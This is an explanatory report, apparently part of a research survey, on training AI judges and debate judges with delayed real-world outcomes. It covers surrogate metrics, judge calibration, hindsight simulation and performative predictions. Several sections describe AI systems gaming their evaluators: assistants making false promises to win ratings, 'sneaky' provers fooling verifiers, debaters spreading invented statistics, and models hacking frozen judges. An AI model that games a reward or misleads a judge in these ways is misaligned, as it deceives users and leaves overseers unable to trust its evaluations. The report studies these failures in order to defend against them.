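This is right only if two key assumptions hold. The first is full mediation, which means that the change affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. A page full of misleading headlines breaks this assumption if it gains clicks while slowly destroying readers' trust, which the clicks do not measure. The second is transportability, meaning that the relationship in the old data also holds in the new test. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that notices that people who are active after seven days are often still active after 60.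 If it then sends everyone a notification on day seven, activity that day will rise but will no longer predict much. (Analysts who learn the relationship from ordinary user data must also assume that nothing else, such as having more free time, drives both measurements.)

The workshop's participants thought that early and late effects usually point the same way, but there are clear exceptions. When Facebook switched off some of its defences against clickbait for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise within three months. An AI judge trained on the early figures would have wrongly learned to favour switching off the clickbait defences and to oppose demoting the trashy videos.

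### Netflix's check on 200 tests

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared early predictions with later results for 1,098 changes in 200 tests at Netflix. Their index used only the first 14 days of data on the outcome they cared about, and they compared it with the average over 63 days. They assumed that Netflix would launch any change with a statistically significant benefit.

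The two methods led to the same decision about 95% of the time. Of the changes that the index would have selected for launch, 79% had a significant benefit after 63 days (its precision). Of all the changes with a significant benefit after 63 days, the index would have selected 65% (its recall). None of the changes it would have selected turned out to be significantly harmful.

Together with the precision and recall, the 95% implies that only about 10% of the changes deserved a launch, so even a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which guarantees some agreement. And two months is a short delay compared with the two years the harm in Facebook's experiment took to show.

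The index may still be worthwhile for Netflix. With a recall of 65%, the company would need to run about 50% more tests to find the same number of improvements, but two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many. Trainers of an AI judge face a similar choice between a few reliable labels and many early ones. However, they need to watch for systematic errors in the early labels, which more tests would not remove.

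### Calibrating a cheap judge on a few costly outcomes

An AI judge's score can itself serve as the early measurement. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), a cheap judge scores every response from an AI system, while a costly and more trustworthy measurement, such as an expert's opinion or a later business result, covers only a small sample. The method has three steps:

1. **Calibrate.** On the sample, fit a curve *f* that turns the cheap score *S* into the expected costly outcome *Y*. The curve may never fall as the score rises. It can also take account of the response's length, because judges often favour long answers.
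2. **Estimate.** Apply *f* to all of the responses, take the average, and add the average error on the sample.
3. **Audit.** For each new system, collect about 50 to 200 costly outcomes and test whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero.

Suppose the calibrated scores of 5,000 responses average 0.72, and on 200 responses with costly outcomes, the true values are 0.02 lower than *f* predicted. The estimate is then 0.70. (To keep the comparison fair, the curve used to predict each of these 200 outcomes comes from the rest of the sample.)

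The audit directly tests whether the calibration carries over to the new system. If it does not, the developers can recalibrate with outcomes from that system or decline to report a value for it.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five AI systems, one of which gave deliberately confusing and unhelpful answers. Raw scores from the cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, ranked 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly on average. Calibration with response length raised this to 94.4%, but it improved the uncertainty estimates more. The raw scores' 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while the calibrated scores' intervals did about 95% of the time.

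The calibration was learned on one system and passed the audit for three others. It failed for the unhelpful system, whose answers the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini judged its own answers and also failed the audit, overrating them by 0.065.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the costly outcome was a score from GPT-5. The experiment shows that a small sample can align a cheap judge with an expensive one, but any errors the two models share would remain. The audit also checks only the average error, so a judge that overrates answers about medicine and underrates answers about law by the same amount would pass. With 100 outcomes and an error standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02, so the audit would usually miss a bias of 0.02 or 0.03.

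Calibration can also fail if the mix of cases changes. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the judge on a sample with 30% positive cases, while the test had 51%, and the estimate was off by 0.14. A correction based on the judge's error rates, similar to the one in surrogate scoring rules, had almost no bias. But it was less accurate when the two mixes were the same.

If the costly outcome also arrives late, a developer cannot run the audit until it does. The developer could calibrate a judge today on last year's outcomes, but would not know until next year whether the calibration holds for a new model.

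### Feedback after simulated consequences

Trainers can simulate the consequences of an AI system's advice instead of waiting for them, and ask for a rating afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with shopping assistants in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). The assistant knows the features of three products, and the customer has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Under the usual method, the customer gives a rating as soon as the conversation ends and can only guess whether the purchase will be a good one, so an assistant can raise its rating by making false promises.

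In hindsight simulation, a language model plays a customer who chooses a product and rates the assistant only after learning whether the product meets a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The assistant gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic, because its words do not affect the television's resolution.

Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit to the customer with a score called utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. In simulations with immediate feedback, the customers' ratings rose during training while utility fell below zero.

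They then had 200 people rate two trained assistants from 1 to 5. Both assistants were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

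The ratings given right after the conversation are almost identical, so a judge trained on them would not have distinguished an honest assistant from a misleading one. Training on ratings given after simulated consequences also improved scores on hallucination and privacy tests unrelated to shopping.

Consequences are unusually easy to simulate in the shop because a table lists every product's features. Nobody has such a table for the effects of a new drug or a change in policy. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulator makes mistakes, since the assistant's words do not influence those mistakes. This removes the reward for misleading the customer, but the mistakes can still distort what the assistant learns. If the simulator wrongly predicts that all cheap televisions break within a year, the assistant will learn to recommend expensive ones. Trainers would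 still need some real outcomes to find errors like this.

### Judgements that change what they predict

Judgements can also affect the outcomes used to score them. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should treat predictions used in hospitals, schools and courts as interventions, because people act on those predictions.

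Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 60% chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without treatment. The hospital treats them, which reduces the chance to 20%, and 20 of them develop it. Compared with these outcomes, the prediction looks 40 percentage points too high. If trainers update the model on them, it will learn to predict a 20% chance for such patients. The hospital may then stop treating them, and about 60 out of every 100 will develop sepsis.

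A prediction can also make itself come true. If an AI judge gives a research proposal a low chance of success and the funder therefore rejects it, the project will produce no results. A careless trainer might record the lack of results as a failure and reward the judge for its low forecast.

Proper scoring rules do not solve this problem. If the judge forecasts a probability *p* and the true chance is *q*, its expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Normally, the judge can affect only the first term. But if people react to the forecast, *q* depends on *p*, and the judge can also improve its score by making the event more predictable.

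Suppose an influential AI judge publishes the chance that a bank will fail. A forecast of 50% keeps depositors fairly calm, and the true chance is 50%, for an expected score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecast of 95% makes them rush to withdraw their money, which raises the true chance to 95%, for an expected score of 0.0475. Both forecasts are accurate once depositors have reacted, but the one that makes the bank likelier to fail gets the better score. If a forecast of 5% would reassure depositors enough to make the true chance 5%, it would also score 0.0475, so the scoring rule gives the judge no reason to choose it over 95%.

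Trainers can remove this incentive by keeping forecasts secret until the events resolve, or by training on past events, which a new forecast cannot change. Neither option fits a judge meant to guide decisions. Such a judge should estimate the probability of the outcome under each possible decision, such as the chance of sepsis with treatment and without it. Trainers can observe only one of these outcomes for each patient, so the labels are again selective, and learning both probabilities reliably may require assigning some patients' treatment at random. Hospitals can do this when doctors are unsure whether a treatment helps, but it would be wrong to withhold an effective treatment just to get a label.

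## A debate judge trained on outcomes while the debaters keep learning

Training makes each debater more likely to repeat whatever won, so a judge's verdicts change the debaters even though they usually don't affect the events under debate. If a verdict is wrong, the debaters may spend months learning to win more verdicts like it before the outcome reveals the mistake.

### Judges trained on correct answers or human verdicts

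In 2023, Michael and colleagues proposed training an AI judge in stages. Developers would collect hard questions with known answers, and trained human judges would decide debates about them. The developers would then train the AI judge on these debates, train debaters against it, and keep supervising the judge as the debaters improved. The judge's training target could be the correct answer, the probability a human judge gave, or a mixture of the two.

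Training on correct answers keeps the judge from copying people's mistakes. But such a judge can score well by recalling the answer and ignoring the debate, and its verdicts then don't reward the debaters for arguing better. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human judgements may help, but they are unsure whether it would fully solve the problem.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before this, the model gave overconfident probabilities, and when it heard only one adviser, it agreed 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half of the time. Fine-tuning improved its accuracy and calibration. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates, with the judge's confidence as the reward.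 This raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a lone adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, came closer to a co-trained judge. A small model, the verifier, checks solutions to school mathematics problems that a larger model, the prover, writes. Each round of training has two steps:

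1. The researchers train the verifier to predict which solutions are correct, using the answer key and solutions by provers from earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The verifier became harder to fool from round to round, but the sneaky solutions also became subtler, and people with limited time got worse at judging them. Retraining helped the verifier keep up with the sneaky solutions but didn't put a stop to them, and it worked because the correct answers were always available.

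As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a debate judge trained on resolved real-world outcomes. The closest work combines debate with outcomes but does not train a judge. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) has AI agents debate trades in simulated markets and measures their returns. One version, with four agents and five rounds, lost 0.27% even though its reasoning-quality scores stayed stable. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that has a single model write both sides of a debate before it forecasts.

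### How well judges use debates

Other recent experiments show what outcome training would need to improve. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. For three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. For the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

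The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only five pairs. A judge might learn to check claims by training on outcome labels, but that training cannot make a critic informative. If the critic is no better than the judge at assessing answers, a well-trained judge will learn to ignore it.

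Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. AI judges started out much more accurate and had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

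People are also sensitive to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective puzzles. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or unnecessary length. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. But training debaters against a judge selects persuasive arguments in much the same way.

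### How quickly training finds a judge's errors

In every setup that Kenton and colleagues tried, a model trained without an opponent learned to exploit the judge. They suspect that strong training would lead a model to exploit any fixed source of reward unless something counteracts it. Weakening the judge sped up the exploitation, although letting Alice answer Bob's critique partly made up for the weaker judge.

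Training on only a fifth of the problems also made exploitation faster. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A trick learned on a few problems may therefore work on most others. For the same reason, a few outcomes might help correct the judge on many questions.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the speed by training two small models on school mathematics against frozen judges, with no opponent. Wang's measure is the share of wrong answers rejected before training that the judge now accepts. For example, if a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and now accepts 44%, the share is 24/80, or 30%.

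Across 12 model-judge pairings, the average time to reach 30% ranged from 13 to 49 training steps. One weak judge went from accepting 68% of answers to accepting 100% within 150 steps, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Even the most accurate judge came to accept about half of all wrong answers.

A model that took one such step a week would take 26 steps before a six-month outcome arrived, enough to reach 30% in nine of the 12 pairings. Real training usually takes many steps a day. An opponent like Bob can slow the exploitation but does not rule it out.

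### A trick that spreads before its first label

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the delay does. Developers hold 500 debates a week on questions that resolve after 26 weeks, and they update the debaters every week. In week 0, 1% of debates contain a trick that fools the judge, such as an invented statistic. Because the trick wins, its share doubles with every update:

Share after *n* updates = 1% × 2ⁿ, up to 100%

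The trick reaches 64% of debates in week six and all of them in week seven. The first label on it arrives in week 26, twenty weeks after it reached 64%. (In practice, growth would slow as the trick became common. If its odds doubled each week instead of its share, it would still be in 91% of debates by week ten.)

The first labels are also too few to be useful. Suppose the side that uses the trick is right half the time, but the judge gives it an 80% chance. The formula from forecasting tournaments implies that trainers need about 44 resolved examples to distinguish this 30-point error from luck, even if they already know which debates to compare. The outcomes that arrive in week 26 include only five debates with the trick, because they come from the week when it was rarest. The total number of resolved debates with the trick passes 44 in week 29. By then the judge has decided 14,500 debates,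 80% of which contained the trick.

The table shows what changes if the developers update the debaters less often or include some questions that resolve within a week.

| Debater updates | Questions | Week when 44 examples have resolved | Share of debates before then with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | All take 26 weeks | 29 | 80% |
| Every four weeks | All take 26 weeks | 32 | 28% |
| Weekly | 5% resolve within a week | 8 | 28% |
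| Weekly | 20% resolve within a week | 6 | 11% |

Less frequent updates help because the trick has fewer chances to spread before its first label. However, to keep it below 10% of debates until week 26, developers could update the debaters only three times, so the debaters would learn very slowly. In the model, every update is also the same size. If developers did four weeks' worth of training in each monthly update, the trick could spread as far as it would with weekly ones.

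Including fast questions works better and does not slow the debaters down. But it helps with slow questions only if the judge applies what it learned from the fast ones. The judge sees the deadline in each question, so it could learn to distrust invented statistics only in debates about next week. Debates about 2050 may also involve tricks that never come up in short-range debates.

Once the judge stops rewarding the trick, training will push the debaters to find another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends updating the judge alongside the model it evaluates, but warns that the two may end up in a less visible form of reward hacking. With a 26-week delay and no questions that resolve sooner, each new trick would also go uncorrected for at least 26 weeks.

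### Replaying old questions with today's debaters

Developers can remove the wait by backtesting, which means having today's debaters argue about old questions with known outcomes and scoring the judge immediately. In the model above, 100 of these debates a week would provide 44 examples of the trick by week five. Unlike fast questions, the old questions can have the same 26-week horizon as the live ones.

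As in other backtests, the outcome can leak. Debates make leakage harder to prevent because the judge and both debaters could know the outcome.

If the judge already knows the outcomes, its scores are misleading. Suppose it remembers the answers to 30% of the old questions and has an average Brier score of 0.20 on the rest. Its overall score will be about 0.14, but it will still score 0.20 on live questions. It also learns nothing about the debaters' tricks from questions it can answer from memory. Developers can check whether the judge remembers outcomes by asking it for a probability before it reads the debate, as Michael and colleagues did with their human judges. If it is confident and right much more often than the available evidence would justify, it probably does.

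Hiding names may make it harder for a model to recall outcomes. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested AI trading agents on past falls in share prices, with and without the company's name. One agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, bought shares that gained an average of 1.53% over 20 days when it was shown the names, and 0.38% when it was not. This is consistent with the model having memorized what happened, though luck could explain some of the difference. In debates, hiding names also removes background knowledge that the debaters could legitimately use.

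A judge with an older knowledge cutoff is safer and leaves more old questions to choose from. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current models as judges when they train the next generation, so the judge would often have an older cutoff than the debaters. But the supply of questions is limited, because a judge trained on a question's outcome may remember that outcome the next time it sees the question.

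The debaters' newer knowledge causes a different problem if it includes the outcome, because one of them then knows that it is defending the truth. The debate tests how well the judge can learn from informed advocates, as in Michael and colleagues' short-story debates. This is good practice for supervising experts who know the answer, but not for forecasting, where nobody does.

For example, suppose the more convincing side is right 90% of the time when the debaters know the outcome, but only 65% of the time on live questions. A judge that learned to say 90% would have an expected Brier score on live questions of:

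(0.90 − 0.65)² + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.29

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so this training would have made the judge worse than useless as a forecaster.

Debaters who know the outcome can also reveal it without mentioning it. Suppose ten analysts each warned about a different bank, and one of those banks later failed. A debater who knows which bank failed will quote the analyst who warned about it. The warning is old enough to pass any date filter, but the choice to quote it leaks the outcome. The judge may then learn to trust lone warnings, most of which turn out to be wrong.

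Developers can reduce this risk by starting from a debater whose original training data ends before the old questions open. Debate training can then teach it the latest tactics without exposing it to later news. This separation is hard to maintain if the debaters also train on live questions, because they may remember the recent articles they read for those questions. Developers should therefore test the debaters' memory too, by asking them for forecasts without any evidence.

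### Which errors outcomes can correct

Outcomes can correct a judge's error if the error recurs often enough on questions that resolve. A shift of 8.6 percentage points, like the one in the detective debates, takes about 540 examples to detect. If the rhetoric that causes the shift appears in 1% of debates, the trainers need outcomes from about 54,000 debates.

This is less of a problem for tricks that win debates, because training makes them common. Outcomes are much less useful against rare errors, even very harmful ones. If a judge approves one dangerous plan in every 10,000, its average score will hardly change.

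Training on outcomes can fail to correct even a common trick if the side that uses it is usually right. Suppose stronger debaters choose the correct side 80% of the time and also invent more statistics. A judge that gives the side with the invented statistics an 80% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated, so training would teach it to keep trusting them. Randomly assigning the debaters to sides, as Arnesen and colleagues did, removes this correlation between inventing statistics and being right. But developers often want a model to choose its own answer, as Alice does, because they plan to use that answer.

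Outcomes also can't correct a judge's error when the label contains the same error. If the judge and the person who resolves the question both believe the same false press release, the label will match the judge's mistaken verdict. And if the judge's verdicts determine which projects go ahead, only those projects will have labels, just as bail data include outcomes only for defendants who were released.

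Many debates are about questions that never resolve, such as whether a policy is fair or whether an abandoned research plan would have worked. Training on questions that do resolve may still help, since a judge that learns to catch invented statistics in debates about inflation might also catch them in debates about fairness. Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on questions unrelated to forecasting, but Mule and colleagues' judge of research ideas did much worse on leaderboards from other fields.

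For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for ground truth. It could catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors that both judges share. Developers could look for shared errors by comparing both judges' answers with known outcomes, but only on the kinds of questions that eventually resolve.

Training the judge on outcomes can also change which tricks the debaters keep using. Suppose they learn to invent statistics, which works on every question, and to exaggerate distant trends, which works only on questions about 2050. The judge can learn from resolved questions to reject invented statistics, and its Brier score will improve. But the questions about 2050 haven't resolved, so debaters can keep winning them by exaggerating trends. If the use of this trick doubles with each update, it could spread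 from 1% of the debates about 2050 to all of them in seven updates.
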